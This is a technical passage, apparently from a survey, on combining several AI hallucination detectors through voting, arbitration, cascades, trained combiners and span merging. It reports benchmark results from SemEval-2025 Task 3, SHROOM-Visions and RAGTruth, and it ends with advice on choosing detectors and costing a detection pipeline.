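Ren and colleagues conclude that the models tend to make the same errors, but they didn't measure the overlap. As a rough estimate from their published rates, if the models' errors had been independent, the first panel would have caught about 170 hallucinations with 63 false alarms, and the five-model panel about 155 with 31. The panels actually caught only slightly fewer hallucinations than that, but they raised far more false alarms, 110 and 96 respectively.

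So the models appear to have flagged many of the same responses that the annotators had judged sound. Some of those responses may contain errors that the annotators overlooked. In Atasoy and colleagues' review, nearly all the summaries that two models had both flagged contained such errors.

### The case for diverse panels

People who recommend panels of different models often cite Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models of the time, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with the much larger GPT-4. The main task was to decide whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer. The scores below are Cohen's kappa with human judgements:

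| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much. But all three small models also beat GPT-4 individually on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and two of them did on HotpotQA. The panel scored 0.014 higher than its best member on Natural Questions, 0.004 higher on TriviaQA and 0.006 lower on HotpotQA. Most of its lead over GPT-4 therefore came from using models that suited the task, and voting added little.

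GPT-4's prompt was also part of the problem. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using background knowledge when it only needed to compare two answers. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

The panel had a clearer advantage at ranking chatbots. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with one based on people's votes, compared with 0.883 for the best single judge. The researchers averaged the judges' scores for this task, so one judge's bias toward text from its own model family could partly cancel out. Averaging away this kind of general bias helps less with detection, where the user needs the right verdict on each passage.

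*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee that votes on which text in image descriptions is hallucinated. The committee beat every member in all four languages on IoU and on how well its scores matched the share of annotators who marked each character. The best setting required two votes, which recovered some errors that the cautious fine-tuned members had missed and removed false alarms that only one member raised. With three votes required, the committee labeled error types slightly more accurately in three languages but marked less of the hallucinated text.

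### Pooling answers instead of verdicts

Several models can also answer a question themselves, and their disagreement can serve as a warning. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, sampled about 40 answers to each question, divided equally among the models in a team. They grouped answers with the same meaning, took the largest group as the team's answer, and calculated semantic entropy from the share *P* of answers in each group:

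entropy = −Σ *P* log *P*.

If one model gives the same wrong answer 40 times, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. If half the samples come from a second model that consistently gives a different answer, the entropy rises to 0.69. Combining samples from two models can therefore expose the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

To keep the comparison fair, each single model had as many samples as a whole team. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member. The average improvement was 1.8% over the best member and 5.6% over the median member.

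Of the teams chosen only for strength, 81% beat their best member on AUROC, compared with 68% of those chosen only for being evenly matched. Weak models often disagreed with correct answers, which made those answers look doubtful. Till and colleagues also warn that if only one model knows a niche subject, the others can outvote it.

However, as in Dey and colleagues' comparison, each team or model was scored only on its own answers. The result supports using a team to answer questions, but it doesn't show how many errors the team would find in a text someone else supplied.

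### Arbitration

Arbitration runs two detectors and calls a third judge only when they disagree. If the third judge is an ordinary detector that answers yes or no, arbitration always gives the same verdict as a majority vote, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Liu and colleagues got identical verdicts from the two rules, but arbitration cost roughly half as much.

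Arbitration can do much better than voting if the third judge has more information than the detectors. The judge could be a person with the source document or a model that can search for evidence. In the running example, A and B disagree about 70 real errors and 90 sound passages. A perfect arbiter would settle all 160 correctly, leaving 165 caught errors and the 10 false alarms that A and B share, for an F1 of 0.88.

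Even a perfect arbiter would never see the 35 errors that both detectors missed. It would also need 160 reviews, which is a lot of work to catch 15 more errors and raise 30 fewer false alarms than A alone.

### Cascades

A cascade runs one detector first and passes an item to the next only if the first detector's confidence is below a threshold. The next detector's verdict then replaces the earlier verdict. Most cascades start with a cheap model and save the expensive one for difficult items.

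Liu and colleagues reversed the usual order to see whether weaker decision models could help a stronger one. For each type of hallucination, they took the three decision models with the highest balanced accuracy and put the best one first. It sent its least confident verdicts to the second model, which could send its own least confident ones to the third. The researchers tested 36 combinations of the share sent on at each step, which ranged from 0% to 50%.

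The table shows balanced accuracy (%) for the best combination. The cross-fitted gain is a fairer estimate because the researchers chose the settings on four-fifths of the items and tested them on the rest.

| Type of error | Strongest member alone | Cascade | Gain | Cross-fitted gain | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9 | 82.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 81.6 |
| Fabricates or overclaims | 82.7 | 84.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 82.0 |
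| Isn't supported by the source | 82.7 | 84.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Ignores an instruction | 71.1 | 71.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 78.9 |

On the first three types, the gains over the strongest member remain statistically significant after cross-fitting. The cascade matched or slightly exceeded Sol at 1% to 3% of the cost, although its cross-fitted leads over Sol could be due to chance. The cross-fitted figures are still slightly optimistic because the researchers used all the items to choose the models and their order.

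The same three models did worse with the other rules. Voting and arbitration gained about one point over the strongest member on the two factual types and scored below it on the other three. A vote lets the two weaker models overrule the strongest one even when it is confident and right. The cascade sent the weaker models only 20% to 30% of items for the three types where it helped, and accuracy fell when it sent more.

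For source conflicts, the best cascade never used its third model. Decider judged 80% of the responses itself and passed the rest to Jev, which flags more readily. Passing them on may have worked partly like lowering Decider's threshold, since Decider rarely flags sound responses in this category but misses many hallucinated ones. Liu and colleagues kept that threshold at 0.5, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain a better threshold alone would have produced.

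On self-contradictions, passing any cases to another detector lowered the score. Decider's errors overlapped more with those of the other decision models on this type than on any other (Jaccard overlap of 0.51 to 0.57). The models' confidence also predicted their errors less well on self-contradictions and ignored instructions than on source conflicts and fabrications.

### Confident misses

A cascade can't correct an error that the first detector makes with confidence, because no other detector checks the item. The cascade's benefit therefore depends on how many of the first detector's errors fall below the confidence threshold.

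Sol would make a poor first stage for this reason. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, where it served only as a comparison, Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its errors. If a cascade passed on everything below 0.9, the next model would get 12% of the items and could correct at most 31% of Sol's errors.

Luna made 47% of its errors with that much confidence, and the other four decision models made between 10% and 30% of theirs. Clef had the lowest share of confident errors, but only a quarter of its verdicts were that confident, so a cascade with the same threshold would send most cases on to the next stage. These figures combine misses and false alarms, so a user who mainly cares about misses would need to count the confident misses separately.

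Confidence is still somewhat useful. Across the five decision models, a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the more usual order, with the cheap Jev first and GPT-6 Astra, a larger OpenAI model, second. The models mostly chose the better of two responses, which is a different task from finding hallucinations. On 1,610 pairs, with a threshold fixed in advance, Jev passed 31% of them to GPT-6 Astra. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

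Jev suited the first stage because it was rarely confident when wrong. On these pairs, 12% to 21% of its errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6's. Li and colleagues tried eight cheap or open models as the first stage, and only Jev's cascade stayed within two points of GPT-6 and saved at least 30% of the cost on both sets of pairs.

The savings shrink when the task is hard for the cheap model. On two new sets where Jev trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and cut the cost by only a quarter. Jev's confidence was also less reliable when the worse response was more elaborately written.

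With about 100 labelled examples, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious choice, based on the lower end of a confidence interval, reduced the risk to about 5%.

Sending a detector's confident verdicts to another model may not correct the errors among them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Li et al.) found that three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors when grading responses against set criteria. In the same study, a cascade starting with Jev saved money but barely beat the best single judge.

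### A second check on everything the first detector passed

Another arrangement suits someone who mainly wants to catch more errors. Detector A checks everything, and detector B then checks whatever A passed, regardless of A's confidence, so B can catch errors that A confidently missed. A person or a model with evidence reviews B's flags.

In the running example, B would raise 75 flags on text that A had passed, and 15 of them would be correct. A perfect reviewer would keep those 15 and reject the rest, raising F1 from 0.77 to 0.81. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would keep 12 real errors and 12 false alarms. The kept flags would have a precision of 50%, above the break-even of 38.5%, so F1 would still rise to 0.78.

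The amount of reviewing depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses contain a hallucination, and Decider and Sol perform as they did on RAGTruth. Decider would miss about 16. Sol would catch about 13 of those but also flag about 246 sound responses that Decider had passed. The reviewer would have to read about 20 responses for each hallucination found. Raising Sol's threshold would reduce the reviewing, but Sol would catch fewer hallucinations.

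B also has to read nearly everything, which a cascade avoids, so this arrangement is most attractive when B is a cheap decision model or a small tagger. Jev checked all the RAGTruth responses for $0.22, so the reviewer's time would usually cost far more.

Liu and colleagues didn't test this rule. The closest evidence is Cecil and Freedman's check of MedExpert, which experts had already reviewed once. New experts confirmed most of the errors that only GPT-5 had flagged. A second detector would probably add less if the first detector were good and missed many of the same errors.

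### Trained combiners

A trained combiner learns from labelled examples how much to trust each detector. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each detector's score a weight and adds them up:

log-odds of a hallucination = *w*₀ + *w*A × A's score + *w*B × B's score.

With two detectors that only say yes or no, there is little to learn. The running example has just three groups of flagged text:

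| Flagged by | Real errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95 | 10 | 90% |
| A only | 55 | 30 | 65% |
| B only | 15 | 60 | 20% |

To maximise F1, a combiner would flag the top two groups and ignore the third, which is the same as using A alone. If it has the detectors' scores, it can separate cases within a group. It might flag a passage that B rates at 0.95 and A at 0.45, but not one that B rates at 0.55 and A at 0.02. It can then keep an error that only B caught, even though most of B's lone flags are wrong.

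An early example is Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo several differently worded prompts for checking summaries and fed the yes-or-no verdicts into 16 combiners, including a plain majority vote. Each combiner trained on other datasets than the one used to test it. With five prompts, balanced accuracy (%) on the four test sets was:

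| Method | AggreFact-XSUM | HaluEval | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 69.1 | 72.7 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
| Majority vote | 69.6 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 73.7 |
| Logistic regression | 67.0 | 72.5 | 63.8 | 72.9 |
| LabelModel | 71.9 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 79.4 |

LabelModel, which estimates each prompt's reliability from the agreement among the prompts' verdicts, was clearly better than the best prompt on two sets and slightly worse on the other two. Logistic regression never beat the best prompt. This comparison favors the best prompt, since a user wouldn't know in advance which one that would be. Chandler and colleagues also varied only the prompt, so the verdicts probably shared many of GPT-4's errors, and yes-or-no verdicts discard any information about confidence.

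Combiners did better in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), which combined up to 17 uncertainty scores based on how much repeated answers varied, the generator's token probabilities, and a model's rating of the answer. A trained combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 pairings of generator and dataset. The gains were usually a few hundredths. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one set of maths problems, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.88.

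The comparison used the best of four combiners in each setting, which favours combining, and the single score that did best on the test data, which favours single scores. The simpler combiners often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers. Finding the best single score also requires labelled answers, so training a combiner adds little work.

These combiners also worked better on new data than DEEP's logistic regression did. When trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same kind, they beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, and their AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than when they were trained on the second dataset itself. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test larger changes, such as training on maths and testing on factual questions.

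Combining scores helped more often when the scores were more varied. Combinations of scores based only on repeated sampling and other text output beat the best single score of that kind in 19 of 20 settings, while combinations of six scores calculated from the same token probabilities beat the best of those six in only 11. The study shows that different signals can complement each other, but all of these scores measure uncertainty about an answer, so it leaves open how much a detector from another model family would add.

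A detector may add nothing to a combination even if it catches many errors that the others miss. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in tool calls, the structured commands that a model writes to operate other software. One detector used patterns in the model's attention, meaning how strongly each token draws on the others, and the other used hidden states. Across seven models, 14% to 31% of the hallucinated calls were caught only by the attention detector, and at most 7% were caught only by the hidden-state detector.

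Noël and colleagues then took a weighted average of an attention-based score and the hidden-state score, choosing the weight on separate data. The average changed AUROC by −0.020 to +0.004 relative to the best single detector for each model. For several models the best weight on the attention score was 0.1 or less, so the average was mostly the hidden-state score. They conclude that the two signals detect overlapping failures and advise users to choose one.

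Their count of unique catches leaves out false alarms, so the attention detector may simply have flagged more calls at the threshold they used. AUROC removes the advantage of flagging more calls because it compares rankings across all thresholds.

The test sets were small, though (roughly 110 to 150 calls per model), so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. On a harder set of calls, averaging raised AUROC for one of three models from 0.80 to 0.84, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.95. Noël and colleagues also trained a combiner on all the underlying features, and it did no better. It had about 100,000 hidden-state features, only a few hundred attention features, and far too few examples to learn a useful weight for each. Chauhan and colleagues gave their combiner one score from each detector, which left it much less to learn.

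## Merging marked spans from several detectors

The usual rules for combining detectors assume that every detector labels the same items, such as responses or claims. Span detectors have no fixed list of items, so two of them can mark the same error with different start and end points. A word-by-word vote may then shorten the marked text or miss the error entirely.

Take the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost 4 million pounds", and suppose that "1932" and "4 million pounds" are both wrong. Detector A marks "opened in 1932", B marks "1932" and C marks "cost 4 million pounds". These are the results of merging their marks:

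| Rule | Text marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of words | "opened in 1932", "cost 4 million pounds" | 4/7 | 4/4 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote on each word | "1932" | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| All three must mark the word | nothing | none | 0/4 | 0 |
| Two-stage method (below), keeping every candidate | "1932", "cost 4 million pounds" | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.89 |

C has the best F1 of the three detectors, at 0.75, although it missed the date error. The union catches that error but has a slightly lower F1, because A also marked the correct words "opened in". A majority vote unmarks those words, but it also unmarks the wrong cost, which only C had marked.

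A vote can even miss an error that most of the detectors caught. Suppose five detectors check the sentence, and three of them mark the cost, one as "cost 4", one as "4 million" and one as "million pounds". No word gets more than two of the five votes, so a majority vote marks nothing.

### A two-stage method

We can avoid this by first deciding whether there is an error, and only then deciding which words it covers:

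1. Convert every mark into start and end positions in the original answer, counted in characters.
2. Put marks that share at least one character into the same group. Each group is a candidate error.
3. Decide whether to keep each candidate, using a combination rule or adjudication. Each detector has one vote per candidate, however many words it marked.
4. For each candidate kept, count only the detectors that marked it, and keep the characters that more than half of them marked.
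5. Remove spaces and punctuation from both ends.

In the bridge sentence, A's mark covers characters 12 to 25, B's covers 22 to 25 and C's covers 31 to 51. A's and B's marks overlap, so they form one candidate, and C's mark forms another. If we keep both candidates, the first shrinks to "1932", the only text that A and B both marked. Only C marked the second, so "cost 4 million pounds" stays as it is.

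A majority rule at step 3 would still drop the cost, because only one of the three detectors marked it. Grouping helps a majority vote when several detectors mark different spans for the same error. In the five-detector case, three marked the cost, so the candidate passes and step 4 keeps only "4 million", which is shorter than the full error but still shows a reader where to look.

Language models count characters badly, so at step 1 it is better to have them mark errors inside a copy of the answer than to ask them for positions. A program can then work out the positions from the marks. In *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Liu and Chen (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B mark a copy instead of giving positions, and IoU on English answers rose from 0.337 to 0.400.

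### When grouping fails

A long mark can join two errors into one candidate. If a fourth detector marks "opened in 1932 and cost 4 million pounds", its mark overlaps the other three, so step 2 produces a single candidate. Only "1932" has more than half of the four votes, so the merge drops the wrong cost even though two detectors marked it.

For example, the merged system that Mitrović and colleagues built marked the Italian for "Jamie Jones and Sean Tyas" as one error, while the annotators had marked the two names separately.

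One remedy is to group the shorter marks first, then count the long mark as a vote for each group it overlaps. This would keep both errors in the bridge sentence. But a rule that recognises bridging marks is hard to write. In the five-detector case, "4 million" also overlaps two marks that don't touch each other, yet all three belong to the same error.

A length limit can help, because most errors are short. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 marked spans in RAGTruth. Half have five tokens or fewer, and only 9% have more than 20. A person or a model could split spans longer than 20 tokens into separate claims.

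Grouping also fails when marks for the same error don't touch. If one detector marks "4" and another marks "pounds", step 2 creates two candidates with one vote each. Joining marks across short gaps would suit RAGTruth, where the token after a hallucinated one is also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after one that isn't.

It would suit Mu-SHROOM less well, because the annotators often marked separate words. In an Italian phrase about two Olympic gold medals in 1952, they marked "two", "gold" and "1952" but not the words in between.

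### Results from Mu-SHROOM

Many teams in the 2025 Mu-SHROOM competition merged marks from several models or runs. The two official scores were IoU against the hard labels and Spearman's rank correlation between a detector's score for each character and that character's soft label. *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, by the organisers Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), reports high disagreement among annotators about spans, which soft labels preserve.

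We can treat several detectors like a group of annotators and score each word by the share of detectors that marked it. Pukemo, Levykin and colleagues (2025), in *iai_MSU at SemEval-2025 Task-3*, give the example of three runs that mark "silver", "silver medal" and "won a silver medal". The word "silver" scores 1, "medal" scores two-thirds and "won a" scores one-third. Their system averaged six runs of GPT-4o and came first in English, with an IoU of 0.651. They don't give test scores for the single runs, so we can't tell how much the averaging helped.

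Other teams did compare merged and single systems, and merging improved correlation more reliably than IoU. In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) combined five systems. In English, the combination had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 for the individual systems. The individual systems had IoUs of 0.53 to 0.60, while the combination had 0.61 in one of the paper's tables and 0.58 in another. The combination had a lower IoU than the best single system listed in ten of the 14 languages and a higher one in three.

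Mitrović and colleagues merged up to 18 runs, from six models with three prompts each. A merged version had the best correlation in all ten languages they tested, but a single run had the best IoU in seven. The IoU comparison somewhat favours single runs, because there were 18 of them and only three merged versions.

Merging detectors can raise correlation without catching any new errors, because averaging makes the scores finer. A detector that gives all its marks the same score sorts characters into only two groups, while the average of five such detectors can have six levels. A gain in correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that the merged detectors find more errors.

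Rykov, Olisov and colleagues (2025), in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, provide a useful comparison between repeating a stronger detector and adding a weaker one. Their stronger detector was a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The weaker one was a classifier that used the generator's token probabilities and related measures of uncertainty. These are the average test scores:

| Detector | IoU | Correlation |
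|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one output | 0.534 | 0.514 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, five varied outputs merged | 0.566 | 0.575 |
| Uncertainty classifier | 0.457 | 0.437 |
| Qwen and the classifier merged | 0.581 | 0.529 |

Merging several outputs from Qwen raised IoU by 0.031. Adding the weaker detector raised it by another 0.015 but lowered the correlation. On the validation data, which the researchers used to choose each language's weights, adding the weaker detector appeared to raise IoU by 0.040. The weights probably fitted that data too closely, so measuring the gain on answers not used to choose them would be more reliable.

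Removing punctuation and spaces from the ends of marks also raised IoU, by 0.3% on average and by 2.2% in English, enough to move the team from ninth to sixth. Rounding marks to include or exclude whole tokens lowered average IoU by about 1%.

*MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes the system closest to the two-stage method. One model marked possible errors, three others gave each one a probability, and the system kept those whose probabilities averaged at least 0.7. It came first in Arabic and Basque.

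Changing the first model, which marked the errors, from Qwen-2.5-Max to Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the average IoU over 11 languages from about 0.55 to 0.62. The other three models could only vote on its marks, so they couldn't recover an error it had missed. Pooling marks from all four models before the vote would remove this limit but leave more marks to check. Hikal and colleagues don't report scores without the vote, so its benefit is unclear.

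Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, looked for tokens that changed when a model answered the question again. They matched each token in the original answer to a token in each new answer and measured how similar the two were in meaning and context. They flagged tokens whose median similarity was below a threshold.

The average IoU over ten languages was 0.409 when the generator itself produced the new answers and 0.469 when GPT-4o-mini did. This fits the earlier finding that a generator often repeats its own errors, but GPT-4o-mini was also the more capable model, which could explain some of the difference.

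Asking GPT-4o-mini to mark the errors directly gave a higher average IoU (0.517) than comparing answers, but comparing answers did better in Finnish (0.601 against 0.538) and French (0.571 against 0.486). GPT-4o-mini may therefore find different errors when it answers the question than when it checks an existing answer. Wastl and colleagues didn't merge the two methods, so this remains untested.

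A good single detector can still outperform several combined. Chandler, Abburi and colleagues (2025), in *Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, trained a small classifier on hidden states from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using only about 500 labelled answers. The classifier ranked first in French, with an IoU of 0.647, and in the top ten in 12 other languages.

### Span ensembles from 2026

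*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a later competition in the same series, on text from models that process images. The committee in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* first converted each judge's marks to characters, then joined neighbouring characters with the same error type and probability into spans.

Its voting rule was deliberately inclusive because the gold labels contained everything that any of three annotators had marked, and most gold spans came from only one of them. Mu-SHROOM's hard labels include only what more than half of the annotators marked, so a stricter rule may work better there. It helps to check how a paper's gold labels were made before copying its voting threshold.

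Combining two detectors may not improve results even when they often disagree. In *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small trained detector and a large prompted judge disagreed on about 30% of tokens. The researchers averaged their scores at each character, but results on the validation data stayed flat as long as the small detector had at least 80% of the weight, and fell sharply when its weight dropped below about half.

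The large judge scored no better on that data than a detector that marked nothing. It also gave each phrase a single score, which obscured the small detector's finer distinctions between characters.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving less weight to models whose scores agree poorly with labelled validation data. This reduces a weak model's effect on the average, but it can also reduce the influence of a detector that is poor overall but good at finding one kind of error. Such a detector may be more useful for proposing candidate spans for adjudication than for contributing to the average.

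### Putting scores on the same scale

Averaging works badly if the same score means something different for each detector. Suppose detector A scores its flagged words at 0.95 but is correct on only 60% of them, while detector B scores its flagged words at 0.55 and is correct on 80%. Both give 0.05 to words they don't flag. A word flagged only by A then averages 0.50, and one flagged only by B averages 0.30, even though B's flags are more reliable.

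Calibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often words with that score are really wrong. A simple method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to each detector's scores on labelled text:

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*)).

If calibration changes the flagged scores to 0.60 and 0.80 and leaves the 0.05 alone, the averages become 0.325 for A's word and 0.425 for B's. The order is now right, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject both words, so the threshold for the average must be set again after calibration.

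Rykov, Olisov and colleagues trained their classifier partly because uncertainty scores vary between generators and are poor estimates of the chance of an error. For each token, the classifier also used the scores of neighbouring tokens. Huang, He and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was always too high, so they instead used the share of systems that agreed. This share also needs calibration, because systems that make the same mistakes can agree on a false alarm.

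The detectors' labels also need a common unit, such as the word. Wastl and colleagues labelled a word as hallucinated if most of its tokens were. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* marks a word if more than half of its characters fall inside a labelled span.

### Adding a sentence-level detector

A sentence-level detector can flag the bridge sentence as containing an error but can't identify which words are wrong. If we treat its flag as a mark on all ten words, every word gains one vote. This doesn't help locate the error and has the same effect as requiring one fewer vote from the span detectors.

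It is better to use the sentence score as evidence that adjusts the span tagger's scores:

log-odds that a word is wrong = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × tagger's log-odds + *w*₂ × sentence detector's log-odds.

The weights come from labelled examples. Suppose the tagger gives "1932" a probability of 0.40 and "bridge" 0.05, and a sentence flag adds 1 to the log-odds of both. Their probabilities rise to 0.64 and 0.13, so a threshold of 0.5 now catches the date without marking the whole sentence. If the sentence detector does not flag the sentence, and that subtracts 1 from the log-odds, the probability for "1932" falls to 0.20. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* also combines the two levels, by giving its word-level detector a score for how well the source supports the whole sentence.

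The sentence detector sometimes flags a sentence in which no word reaches the threshold. The system can then use another model to locate the error, or show the whole sentence as doubtful. Discarding the flag would lose errors that only the sentence detector caught.

In Huang and Lane's tests, GPT-5-mini scored best on sentences and the RAGTruth-trained Llama scored best on spans, so they would be a natural pair to try.

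### Choosing detectors for a pipeline

The work starts with labelled answers from the generator that the detectors will check. The user divides them into three parts, the first for calibrating the detectors, the second for choosing among them and the third for testing the final choice. Each document stays within one part.

The user sets a limit on false alarms, such as 60 per 1,000 answers, and finds the detector that catches the most errors within it. The user then pairs that detector with each of the others in turn, adjusting the thresholds so that the merged marks stay within the same limit. The best partner is the one that catches the most errors the first detector misses, after subtracting any errors lost by making the first detector stricter. The candidates should include a second run of the first detector. Counting separate errors rather than words keeps one long phrase from outweighing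 several wrong dates.

The user can keep adding detectors until the gain is too small to matter. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) uses a similar procedure to combine detectors for whole answers. It ranks them on one half of the validation data, then adds them one at a time using the other half. It stops when AUROC no longer improves or when it has ten detectors.

After reviewers have checked the new flags, the user can calculate what each extra catch costs:

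cost per extra catch = (cost of running the detector + cost of reviewing its extra flags) ÷ extra errors confirmed.

Kasner and colleagues estimated that marking errors in 1,000 short texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about $500 with crowdworkers. Suppose detector B, from the earlier example with 200 spans, costs $10.50 to run and reviewers earn $30 an hour. Checking its 75 extra flags takes five hours and costs $150, which brings the total to $160.50, or $10.70 for each of the 15 extra errors it catches. If the detector were free, the cost per error would fall only to $10, while halving its 60 false alarms would reduce it to $6.70.

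A model's price matters more when a system runs it many times. Liu and Chen ran one model 12 times on each answer, giving it a different role each time, such as a particular kind of expert. An experiment in one language cost $10 with GPT-4o and $0.15 with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had the higher IoU in English (0.550 against 0.520), but GPT-4o did better in French (0.578 against 0.507), so the team chose a model for each language.

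The user should repeat these tests whenever a detector changes. Mitrović and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the model versions they used, because companies often update or withdraw models.

Thresholds also need to be tuned again for each new generator. Wastl and colleagues had no labelled data for four of the languages, so they had to use thresholds from other languages or generators. Comparing the generator's answers with each other gave an average IoU of 0.281 in those languages, barely above the 0.269 from marking every character.

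Saving the labelled answers and the reviewers' decisions reduces the work of repeating a test, because reviewers only need to judge flags they haven't seen before. But if the generator changes, the test set also needs new answers, since the old ones may not contain the new model's errors.
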